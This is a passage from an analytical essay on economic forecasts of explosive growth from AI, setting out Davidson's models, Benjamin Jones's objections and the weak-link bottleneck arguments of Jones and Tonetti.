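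This defence of the failed forecast has independent support, because the fall in births is well documented. But if the model applies only when output can raise the supply of labour, it can't be used to predict when AI or anything else will restore that condition. The model's median date for the first year of explosive growth, which is 2043, then applies only to a hypothetical world in which the condition already holds.

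### A forecast from past changes in growth

To see how much the statistical problems mattered, Davidson built a simpler model, the growth multiplier model. He divided history into periods in which GWP rose by a fixed factor and calculated the average growth rate in each. He then divided each period's growth rate by that of the period before to get a list of multipliers. To project the future, the model picks a multiplier at random from this list, multiplies the latest growth rate by it, calculates how long output will take to rise by the same factor again, and repeats.

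For example, suppose each period is one doubling of output, growth has been 4%, and the draw is 1.25. Growth in the next period is then 5%, and output takes ln 2 / ln 1.05, or about 14 years, to double. The average historical multiplier for a doubling is about 1.4. Roodman's equation gives almost the same figure, 2^0.55 or 1.46, so growth accelerates at a similar pace in both models as the economy expands. Unlike Roodman's, Davidson's projections start from the actual growth rate, and a slow period lowers growth in every later period.

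His preferred version uses periods in which output rises by a factor of 1.6 and gives older multipliers less weight. An observation from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE about a quarter as much. This version gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance by 2043 and 90% by 2065.

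Some of these results depend more on the model's assumptions than others. Without the extra weight on recent data, the median moves only from 2093 to 2084. With a much steeper discount, which gives the 1820 observation a quarter of the weight of a recent one, it moves to 2130. The 15% chance of "never" comes from an unusual feature of the model. Each multiplier the model draws is added to the list for later draws, so a run of slow periods makes further slow periods more likely. When Davidson removed this feature, the chance of "never" fell to zero but the median hardly changed.

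He also tried leaving out the oldest data, with these results for the date of explosive growth:

| Data start in | Roodman's model, 50% chance by | Growth multiplier model, 10% chance by | Growth multiplier model, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2036 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2038 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2037 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2037 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2043 | 2117 |
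| 1800 | 2213 | 2059 | 2302 |

Roodman's model fits poorly when the data start in 1300 or later, so the last three dates in its column are unreliable. The growth multiplier model gives nearly the same median date whether the data start in 10,000 BCE or 1300, so errors in the ancient figures matter much less. But its median is two centuries later when the data start in 1800. The forecast of explosive growth this century therefore depends heavily on including the approach to the industrial revolution and assuming that a similar change could happen again.

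The list of multipliers is also short. With periods of one doubling, the record back to 5000 BCE contains only 14. Davidson admits that the model's assumptions look arbitrary apart from their similarity to Roodman's. He also thinks the model over-corrects by letting a slow period depress growth forever. He expects the truth to lie between the two models, with the effect of a slow period fading over time. Neither model allows for the break between output and population, and doing so would make the forecast dates even later.

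Growth since 2019 has made the early dates much less likely. To reach 30% by 2036, the growth rate would now have to rise tenfold within a decade. If growth stays just under 3%, output will reach 1.6 times its 2019 level around 2035, and the period will be added to the list as a multiplier of about 0.8.

### What 120 steady years can exclude

Davidson's "ignorance story" is a more modest argument for taking explosive growth seriously, and it needs neither Roodman's equation nor Davidson's own model. Growth has risen greatly in the past, and economists do not agree on why. They also do not know for certain why it has been steady in the richest countries since about 1900. Without that knowledge, 120 steady years are not enough to rule out another rise.

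He thinks this holds even if growth rose in a few jumps, as Hanson proposed. Anyone ruling out explosive growth would have to explain why jumps happened before but won't happen again. Being unable to imagine what would cause the next jump is a weak reason to rule it out, because someone in 1600 could not have imagined the factories and machines behind the last one. Even so, an economist in 1600 who predicted continued slow growth would have been right for about two centuries.

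How much probability this argument supports depends on what counts as a similar case. If each year is a case, with the same unknown chance that the current pattern will end, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance of at least one change in the next m years, after n years without one, as m/(n + m + 1). With 126 steady years since 1900 and 74 years left until 2100, that is 37%. If the count begins in 10,000 BCE instead, with farming and industry as the only two changes in 12,000 years, the general form of the rule puts the yearly chance at 3 in 12,002, or about 1.8% over 74 years. Changing the start date therefore changes the answer by a factor of about twenty.

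Counting growth regimes seems more relevant, because the question is whether the present regime will end. In Hanson's three-mode version, world output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting regime and 7.6 times during the farming regime. Output has doubled almost seven times since 1820, and at 3% a year it would double about three more times by 2100. By this count, another change could happen this century. But two past transitions are a tiny sample, and the dates Hanson estimated for the next transition from such counts have already passed.

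Individual countries provide far more cases than the world as a whole, and their growth rates often change. But most of the big increases came from catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. Even China averaged only 9.5% a year during its long catch-up. The record of countries is good evidence that 30% annual growth is very hard to reach with human workers and existing technology, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines could replace the workers.

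These counts estimate the chance of some change in growth, which could be a slowdown or a rise to 5%. They don't make explosive growth likely, but they don't justify treating steady growth as a law either. Davidson relies little on the ignorance story and bases most of his case on a theory of what AI that can replace human workers would do. He puts the chance of explosive growth this century without such AI at about 2%, though he considers 5% to 10% reasonable.

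### A century-ahead forecast from 113 countries

Economists who need forecasts for 2100 usually start from modern data. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Its projections were meant for estimating the damage from carbon emissions, which lasts for centuries. The countries had 97% of the world's people in 2017, but figures exist for at most 52 of them in any year before 1950.

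The method first removes recessions, booms and other movements that last less than about 15 years. For a country with a complete record, this reduces 118 annual figures to 17 numbers that describe its long-run path. The model then splits the logarithm of each country's income into a global factor, which closely follows the average of the rich countries, and the country's own gap from that factor. Gaps tend to close, but very slowly. For most countries, the estimated time for half of a gap's influence to fade is between 78 and 502 years. Groups of countries can also move together, as the fast-growing Asian economies have.

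The growth rate of the global factor can drift up or down for decades, but it tends to return to a fixed long-run average. In the central forecast, world income per person grows by 2.0% a year for a century, which makes it more than seven times as high. The 67% interval runs from 1.1% to 3.0% a year, or a threefold to nineteenfold rise. World income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 2019, almost exactly the central forecast, but seven years is a short time to test a model built to forecast fifty or a hundred years ahead.

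Müller and colleagues stress that their intervals are wide, but 30% growth is far outside them. According to Davidson, models of this type put explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations above the mean, effectively a probability of zero. That comparison overstates how unlikely explosive growth is, because the standard deviation describes average growth over many decades and explosive growth might last only one. Ninety years at 2% followed by ten at 30% average about 4.5% a year, which is between two and three standard deviations above the centre. Davidson's point still holds, because a model that pulls growth back towards a fixed average would almost never generate that path.

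The narrow odds come from both the equations and the sample. Between 1900 and 2017, frontier economies went through wars, a depression and a long post-war boom, but no lasting change comparable to the shift from farming to industry. A similar model fitted in 1700 would have drawn on seventeen centuries in which output grew by an average of about 0.1% a year. Growth of 3% would have looked practically impossible, yet the world reached that rate within about two hundred years.

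Müller and colleagues also acknowledge that 118 years of data contain almost no information about one parameter, which sets how far the growth rate of the global factor can drift. Their estimate of it after using all the data was nearly the same as their starting assumption. Assuming more drift lowered the central forecast and widened the interval, and they accepted that other economists might reasonably assume a different amount. Adding more countries could not solve this problem, because all 113 countries share one global factor with one history.

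Davidson suggests adding a parameter to such models that would let growth accelerate as output rises, as it can in Roodman's model. He expects that a version fitted only to data since 1900 would favour slowing growth and leave a small probability of acceleration. That probability would be much larger than in the existing models, but it would still depend on how much weight the modeller gave to the centuries before 1900.

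## Why growth accelerated, why it steadied and what AI labour would change

A forecaster who gives weight to the centuries before 1900 needs a view on what drove growth then and whether the same process could start again. Davidson bases most of his case on the explanation that growth accelerated while extra output led to more people, steadied when it stopped doing so, and would accelerate again if output could buy artificial workers.

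### The ideas feedback loop

Kremer's theory describes an ideas feedback loop, in which inventions raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people produce more inventions. The economist Charles Jones built another version in 2001. Davidson illustrates the loop with an imaginary society that needs 100 new ideas to double its population. While the society is small, finding them takes 3,000 years. The larger population finds the next 100 in 1,000 years, and a still larger one finds another 100 in 300 years.

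The theory that more people mean more ideas, and therefore faster growth, applies to the world as a whole or to regions cut off from one another, like the five that Kremer compared. Most countries share ideas, so large ones don't grow faster than small ones. In an example that Davidson takes from Charles Jones, Belgium does not grow mainly through the inventions of Belgians.

Most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a change in the structure of the economy around the industrial revolution. In a 2002 model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, production at first depends heavily on land, which is in fixed supply. Once technology is good enough, firms can profitably switch to methods that need little land, which raises the growth rate once. Davidson accepts that such changes happened and that theories built on them give less reason to expect AI to raise growth, but he thinks the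 loop mattered too.

### The demographic transition

From about 1880, the demographic transition, in which people had fewer children as they grew richer, broke the ideas loop in developed countries. Their populations kept growing, but higher output no longer made them grow faster.

The timing fits the theory. Income per person at the frontier stopped accelerating around 1900, about two decades after the change. Growth in world output kept rising until about 1960, which Davidson attributes to poorer countries catching up. The fit is some evidence for the theory, but weaker than a successful prediction would be, because Charles Jones and others already knew about the fall in births and the steady growth that followed, and they wrote fertility equations into their models to produce both. These models are fairly complex, and Davidson warns against trusting them too much because their builders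 designed them to match the record.

### The condition for acceleration

Whether growth accelerates depends partly on how much of production comes from accumulable inputs, those that increase with output. Machines are accumulable in every period, because people invest part of what they produce. Workers were accumulable before 1880, and land never has been. Let X stand for all the accumulable inputs together, Z for the others, and a for the share of production that comes from X:

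Y = A·X^a·Z^(1−a)

If a constant share of output goes into making X and another constant share pays for research, the condition for accelerating growth follows in three steps.

1. Over long periods, X grows roughly in step with Y. With Z fixed, and leaving out constants, this gives Y = A·Y^a, which rearranges to Y = A^(1/(1−a)). If a is one-third, each 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1.5%, because the extra output also pays for more machines.
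2. Research R is a share of output, so it also grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−a)).
3. In the idea production function, technology grows at the rate R^λ/A^β. Substituting for R turns this into A^(λ/(1−a) − β).

If that last exponent is positive, every improvement in technology makes technology grow faster. This happens when λ/(1−a) is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, the condition is:

a + r > 1

When growth speeds up, the stock of machines grows somewhat more slowly than output. This slows the acceleration but doesn't change the condition for it, which in Kremer's model is that the scale effect, B, is above zero.

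Davidson bases r on an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and other economists from about 80 years of US data. They found a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32, so growth accelerates only if a is above about 0.68. Other estimates of r are higher, which would lower this threshold. In a modern economy capital supplies about a third of production, so a + r is about 0.65 and growth does not accelerate but settles at a rate set by the growth of the workforce. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, the equations give output growth of 1.9% and growth in income per person of 0.9%.

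The table keeps r at 0.32 throughout and changes only the share of accumulable inputs. The shares for land and natural resources are illustrative.

| Economy | Accumulable inputs | a | a + r | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, with land's share one-quarter | People and tools | 0.75 | 1.07 | Accelerates |
| Farming, with land's share one-third | People and tools | 0.67 | 0.99 | Just fails to accelerate |
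| Modern | Capital | 0.33 | 0.65 | Steady if the workforce grows steadily |
| Fully automated, with natural resources' share one-tenth | Machines | 0.90 | 1.22 | Accelerates |
| Fully automated, with no fixed input | Machines | 1.00 | 1.32 | Accelerates |

The threshold depends on how the model represents research. Davidson gets a threshold of 0.75 in two other versions, one where research uses human labour alongside machines and one where he measures research in units of output and assumes β is 4. This is still between the values for the modern economy and the fully automated ones.

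### Fewer births or harder ideas

If research was as hard in the past as it is now, the farming rows show that the theory only narrowly explains early acceleration. With land's share at one-third, which Kremer considered generous, growth just misses accelerating. But research was probably easier then. Davidson reports that Charles Jones estimated a β of 0.5 from population and income over the last 10,000 years, which gives an r of 2 if λ is 1. Roodman's long series implies an r of about 1.25. Both estimates assume that the ideas loop drove growth, so neither is independent evidence that it did.

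These higher figures suggest another explanation for the steady growth since 1900: ideas may have become so hard to find that acceleration would have ended whatever happened to births. Davidson checked this by varying the returns to research, r. If population can grow with output and a fixed input accounts for a tenth of production, growth accelerates for any r above 0.1. If only capital can accumulate, and its share is 0.4, growth stays steady for any r below 0.6. Between those values, whether growth accelerates depends on whether population rises with output, not on r. Davidson concludes that the fall in births was the main cause of the steady growth.

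Roodman's 1.25 lies well outside that range. If r had stayed so high, capital and technology would have kept growth accelerating after 1880 even without population growth, but the acceleration stopped. Davidson takes this as strong evidence that r is lower today, and notes that Roodman's method gives about 0.43 when the data start in the year 1000. The fall in births therefore explains the end of acceleration only if r had already dropped below about 0.6, which the US data make believable.

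### Steady growth and stagnation

Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that semi-endogenous growth theory explains twentieth-century growth. In this theory, steady growth in income requires steady growth in research. He prefers it because most other theories of steady growth depend on a coincidence. As technology advances, the easy discoveries run out, but earlier discoveries also make researchers more productive. In many models, growth stays constant only if these two effects cancel exactly, and nothing ensures that they do. Semi-endogenous theory avoids this coincidence because the number of researchers did grow roughly steadily.

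In 2020, the economist Pietro Peretto proposed a way to avoid the coincidence. In his model, profits attract new firms, which spread research spending more thinly and stop growth from accelerating. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, but Davidson sees a few large companies dominating many industries. Davidson still sees about a 25% chance that frontier income will grow by roughly 2% a year until 2100 even if population growth slows, partly because economists may have missed whatever keeps growth steady.

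In the semi-endogenous theory, population growth alone is too slow to produce growth of 2% a year. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the rising share of people who work in research accounts for 58% of US growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. The share of people in research, for example, can't pass 100%. The United Nations also projects that population growth will slow markedly this century.

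If the amount of research stopped growing, technological progress would slow gradually. If TFP growth started at 1.4% a year, the rate behind today's 2% growth in income, and β stayed at 3.1, TFP growth would halve in 23 years and fall to about a quarter of its starting rate by 2100. Income per person would roughly double by then, whereas continued 2% growth would more than quadruple it. According to Davidson, Charles Jones drew the same implication in 2020. The economist Peter Kruse-Andersen projects even slower growth, with income per person rising by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100 even if population growth doesn't slow.

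The theory that predicts large effects from AI labour therefore also predicts slower growth without it. Economists who expect growth to stay near 2% need to explain what will make up for slower growth in the number of researchers.

### Output that can buy workers

Davidson introduces AI with a deliberately extreme case in which a company announces robots that can do any task a human worker can, for less money. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and because output can pay for more robots, labour can accumulate again. The old loop returns, with AI systems in place of people. Davidson says new ideas increase the number of AI workers in three ways: they lead to better computers, more efficient software to run on each computer, and more wealth to spend on both.

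If machines do all the work and there is no fixed input, the production function becomes Y = A·K. Doubling the machines then doubles output, so a is 1 and a + r is above 1 for any positive r. Growth therefore accelerates as long as research produces some progress, however hard ideas are to find. If land or natural resources supply a tenth of production, r only has to be above 0.1 for growth to accelerate.

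If a fraction s of output goes into new machines and a fraction δ of machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·A − δ. Any improvement in technology, A, raises that rate, so growth accelerates as long as technology keeps improving. Davidson adds that if technology reached a physical ceiling, growth would stop accelerating but could continue at a constant and possibly very high rate.

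The condition determines the direction of change but not its timing. Suppose that people invest a quarter of output, that 5% of machines wear out each year, and that a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, roughly the ratio in rich economies today. If TFP growth starts at 1.4% and r is 0.32, output growth starts just under 5% a year and takes about 45 years to pass 30%. If a dollar's worth of machines produced 67 cents from the start, growth would begin at about 13% and pass 30% in about 15 years, even though both economies satisfy the condition by the same margin. How soon explosive growth arrives depends on how cheap and productive the artificial workers are, which cannot be inferred from population history or the value of a + r.

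### Standard models with machines in place of workers

Davidson's second argument starts from the many models economists have built to describe the steady growth since 1900, so it does not rely on ancient history. Davidson changes one assumption in these models, letting machines replace workers much more easily, and finds that they then often produce explosive growth.

The assumption usually concerns the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers can raise output without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1. An elasticity above 1 is a weaker requirement than the robots in Davidson's extreme case, because replacing one worker may still take a very large amount of machinery.

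In a model by the economist William Nordhaus, technology improves at a steady rate, regardless of what happens in the economy. With an elasticity above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%, output approaches A·K, and the growth rate increases exponentially. Growth eventually exceeds any fixed rate, including 30%, but never becomes infinite, so objections to models with a singularity don't apply to this one. Davidson also reports a 2001 model by Hanson in which computers become twice as productive every two years. When computers take over all human labour, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. This result depends heavily on computers continuing to improve that fast.

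When technology is also determined within the model, the results depend on where machines replace workers. The table summarises Davidson's results in the notation used here, with λ = 1.

| Machines can replace workers in | Growth accelerates if | Satisfied with r at 0.32? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) | No |
| Production only | No fixed input limits output | Yes, if land and resources don't matter |
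| Research only | r is above 1 | No |
| Both | a + r is above 1 | Yes, unless fixed inputs are important |

Automating research alone may not make growth explosive. Technology would improve faster while machines were taking over the work, but with r below 1 its growth would then slow again. Davidson still expects explosive growth to follow, mainly because automated researchers could work out how to automate everything else. That expectation is a judgement about what those researchers would discover, not a result of the model.

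Davidson's two arguments support each other less than they seem to. Both assume AI that can replace people in nearly all work, including, for Davidson, cutting-edge scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. They also share much of their mathematics, so a flaw in the idea production function would weaken both. The modern models mainly add that the result doesn't depend on a particular account of farming societies. But economists fitted these models to an economy in which people had to run the machines, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can fairly question whether they still hold under such an extreme assumption about AI.

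### Davidson's probabilities in 2021

In June 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He got this lower bound by multiplying two others, a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one in three that it then makes growth explosive. His central estimate was about 30% in the full report and about 25% in his plain-language summary from the same month.

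The report gives these probabilities for growth in world income per person over the rest of the century. They add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but never explosive | 8% |
| Average between 1.5% and 5% a year | 25% |
| Average below 1.5% a year | 40% |

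Davidson therefore thought the most likely single outcome was growth near or below the bottom of its recent range. He considered a lasting rise to between 5% and 30% much less likely than either stagnation or an explosion. He described his figures as "not at all robust" and thought that on a different day he might have put the probability of explosive growth anywhere from 15% to 60%.

Much of this uncertainty came from forecasts of AI. Davidson drew on Cotra's estimate of about a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2080, and on his own earlier estimate of about 15%. AI practitioners in one survey put the chance of full automation by that year at either 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. Forecasts like these date quickly, so the overall probability from 2021 is a poor guide to what the same reasoning would give with newer evidence about AI. The one-in-three chance that such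 AI would then cause explosive growth is less dated, because it depends more on economics than on when AI arrives. Economists who reviewed the work concentrated on this estimate.

### The reviewers' objections

Benjamin Jones, an economist who had written about AI and growth with Charles Jones, reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy. He admired its account of feedback loops but thought growth of 30% very unlikely. He had several objections. The main one, discussed in the next section, was that the things AI can't do well would come to limit the whole economy.

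He doubted that history offers a precedent. A rise from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argued that history reliably shows growth rising by about three percentage points, and that nobody has ever seen it rise by thirty. Davidson agreed that the ratio depends on the starting figure and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that an economist using the same reasoning in 1600, when growth had risen by only about 0.3 points, would have ruled out growth of 3%. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes arbitrarily low starting figures. His reply shows that projecting from past rises in percentage points is no safer than projecting from past ratios, but it doesn't make another tenfold rise likely, and Davidson did not claim that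 it did.

Benjamin Jones pointed out that 30% annual growth would raise income about 700-fold over 25 years, which he rounded to 1,000. Average income in the United States is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so he argued that the world would have to repeat all the progress in human history several times over within a generation. Davidson answered that this understates past progress, because much early technology supported more people at the same income. He preferred to describe 30% growth as a century of recent progress every decade, which is still extreme.

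New technology also has to replace what already exists. The move from horses to aircraft required airports, supply chains and new skills, and people with the old equipment or skills often try to block the new. Benjamin Jones expected displaced doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers to resist. He added that most countries have not fully adopted technology that is already available. Davidson accepted that politics could cause significant delays, but he thought AI could do much of the work while qualified humans gave formal approval. He also thought a single country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough, because it would prosper until others copied it or it came to dominate the world economy. This is a better argument against a permanent block than against a delay of decades, which could push explosive growth past 2100.

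Another objection challenges the equation Y = A·K itself. Benjamin Jones wrote that even if AI could drive every vehicle, adding more vehicles would not get anyone across town faster, and might create traffic jams. A large gain in transport requires inventing a new way to travel, which may take experiments that can't be hurried, much as physicists must wait years for a new particle collider, however clever their theories are. If he is right, automating a task doesn't make its output scale with the number of machines, and the value of a could stay well below 1 even in an economy with no human workers.

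Davidson answered that output could rise a long way before such limits took hold. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services. Bringing everyone up to that level would be a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30%, using products that already exist. AI could supply unlimited medical advice, teaching and legal help without much new infrastructure, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Benjamin Jones replied that this was now a theory of catch-up growth, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would fix the corruption, conflict and weak property rights that keep poor countries poor. Davidson thought a shortage of skills was also part of the problem, since skilled migrants to poor countries usually earn high salaries, and that AI could supply skills directly.

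The two disagreed less about how long such growth might last. A century of 30% annual growth would multiply income by about 250 billion, which Benjamin Jones considered practically a singularity. He found a limited burst of perhaps ten years more plausible. Davidson agreed that explosive growth becomes less believable the longer it has to last. He made an exception for output that AI systems and robots use themselves, a possibility the economist Anton Korinek had highlighted in his review. If GWP included that output, it could keep growing by 30% a year long after growth in human consumption had slowed.

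## The argument that the slowest tasks hold growth back

Benjamin Jones's main objection to Davidson was that the tasks AI does badly would come to limit the whole economy. If machines make some tasks almost free and leave others as slow as before, the slow ones take up a growing share of the economy's time and money, and total output can't grow much faster than the output of those tasks. Economists call these tasks "weak links". Someone who accepts every feedback loop in Davidson's theory can still expect modest growth for decades, because the loops gain little speed until machines do nearly all the work.

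### An economy with half its tasks free

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In a restaurant it is low, since extra waiters can't make up for missing cooks. Suppose an economy needs two equally important groups of tasks, in amounts x₁ and x₂, and the elasticity between them is 0.5. Output is then:

Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

With both amounts at 1, output is 1. If AI makes the amount of the first group unlimited, 0.5/x₁ shrinks to zero and output only doubles, to 1/0.5, or 2, even though half of all work has become infinitely productive. If the unlimited group covers 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% limit output to 1/0.1, or 10. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that this ceiling exists only when the elasticity is below 1.

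Spending moves towards the slow tasks as the others improve. Suppose AI makes the first group ten times as productive instead of infinitely productive. Output rises to 1.82, and the price of the first group falls so far that its share of spending drops from 50% to 9%. Another tenfold improvement in the same tasks would raise output by only 9%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described how activities with little productivity growth become increasingly expensive relative to the rest.

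The doubling in the example assumes that people who used to do the free tasks don't take up the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate what happens if they do. When half the tasks become free, twice as many people can work on each of the others, which doubles output a second time. When 90% become free, ten times as many people can work on each remaining task, and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The table shows the factor by which output rises at two elasticities.

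| Share of tasks free and unlimited | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Neither assumption about workers is realistic. Displaced accountants would not all make good nurses or electricians, but they wouldn't all stay idle either.

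### When the automated share keeps rising

If the share of tasks that machines do for free stops at 90%, output rises once and then levels off. Continued growth requires machines to keep taking over tasks, and the pattern of growth depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers move to the tasks that remain, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that people still do.

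If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 4% a year indefinitely. If they instead take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth accelerates sharply. Reducing the share of tasks done by humans from 50% to 49% raises output by 4%, reducing it from 10% to 9% raises output by 23%, and reducing it from 2% to 1% quadruples output. Steady progress in automation can therefore produce decades of ordinary growth followed by explosive growth.

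Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this reasoning into growth theory in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, people and machines have a fixed productivity at each task, and the share of tasks that machines do rises at a rate the modeller chooses. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth in the model can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, and that the model can explain why growth and capital's share of income have stayed fairly stable through a long history of automation. Explosive growth is possible in the model if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

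If people must still do some essential tasks and the elasticity is below 1, there is no singularity, however fast everything else improves. Output cannot exceed a fixed multiple of what people achieve on those tasks. In research, the scarce input might be human judgement, time for experiments or computing power. If the elasticity is exactly 1, partial automation can produce a singularity if it meets the condition a + r > 1 from the previous section. Aghion and his co-authors considered a singularity possible in principle, but according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), they found that the sectors hardest to improve would keep growth within bounds.

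### Looking for early signs in the data

William Nordhaus's growth model, which Davidson used, predicts that capital's share of income will rise and growth will accelerate when machines can easily replace workers. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus found that capital's share was rising but productivity growth was not accelerating, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

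Newer figures give a similar picture. In the data Jones and Tonetti use for American private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would pass 80% around 2120. World output has kept growing at about 3% a year, with no sign of the acceleration Nordhaus looked for.

A rising capital share is also ambiguous. It can mean that machines substitute well for people, or that they substitute poorly but have taken over more tasks. A better test is whether computers' share of income has grown. Computing power has become far cheaper and more plentiful, so its share should have risen if it could easily replace other inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence that past computers were poor substitutes for other inputs, but weaker evidence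 about AI, because those computers could do only a limited range of tasks and the figures come from a 2024 data release.

### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Jones and Tonetti used American history to estimate how much bottlenecks matter. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

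Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. One review of published estimates puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent studies give 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits because firms can move tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

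No official statistics show what share of tasks machines do. The researchers, who call their measurement "heroic", therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks that have been essential to each industry for decades and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. The estimates for private business as a whole were 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

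Together with official data on output, capital and labour, these estimates imply that machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The researchers also calculated that if machines had improved just as fast but firms had given them no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This is because better machines would have been confined to work that was already cheap.

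The result depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The history is consistent with rapidly improving machines held back by slow tasks, but it doesn't establish how fast the machines improved.

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to estimate the effect of AI supplying unlimited software. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so output would rise by about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% with 0.3. If AI did all the work that people can do at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. These calculations assume that displaced workers don't move into the remaining jobs. If all of them could do the remaining work equally well, the gain from automating computer work would be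 close to 80%. The software calculation also leaves out programs that automate work in other industries, which could matter far more than cheaper software.

### Projected growth with weak links

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for new ideas, which improve machines a great deal and people slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and his colleagues estimated.

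One version assumes that automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, and the other that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. These results are from the March 2026 draft, which Jones and Tonetti describe as preliminary.

| | Like American business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity growth, relative to people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
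| Projected growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Projected income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The first version gives almost the same growth path for the next 75 years whether or not machines can eventually do every task. After that, if people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year.

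Whether growth explodes in the intermediate case depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. They approximate it as:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity between tasks, 0.5% is people's own yearly improvement and 3% is the initial growth of total output. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. In the version based on American business, x is 1.7% and σ is 0.3, which puts Φ just below 1. But σ is uncertain, and changing it alone to a plausible 0.5 would raise Φ to 1.3 and eventually make growth explosive. The explosion could still take a long time, since it takes about 40 years even in the computer-industry version, where Φ is about 2.

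The computer-industry version begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend in American income per person. It shows what would happen if machines across the whole economy were already improving that fast. In his May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) presented newer results in which growth in this version reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that figure to 2040.

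Jones makes the general argument in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026). He considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive. In the working-paper version, Jones explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

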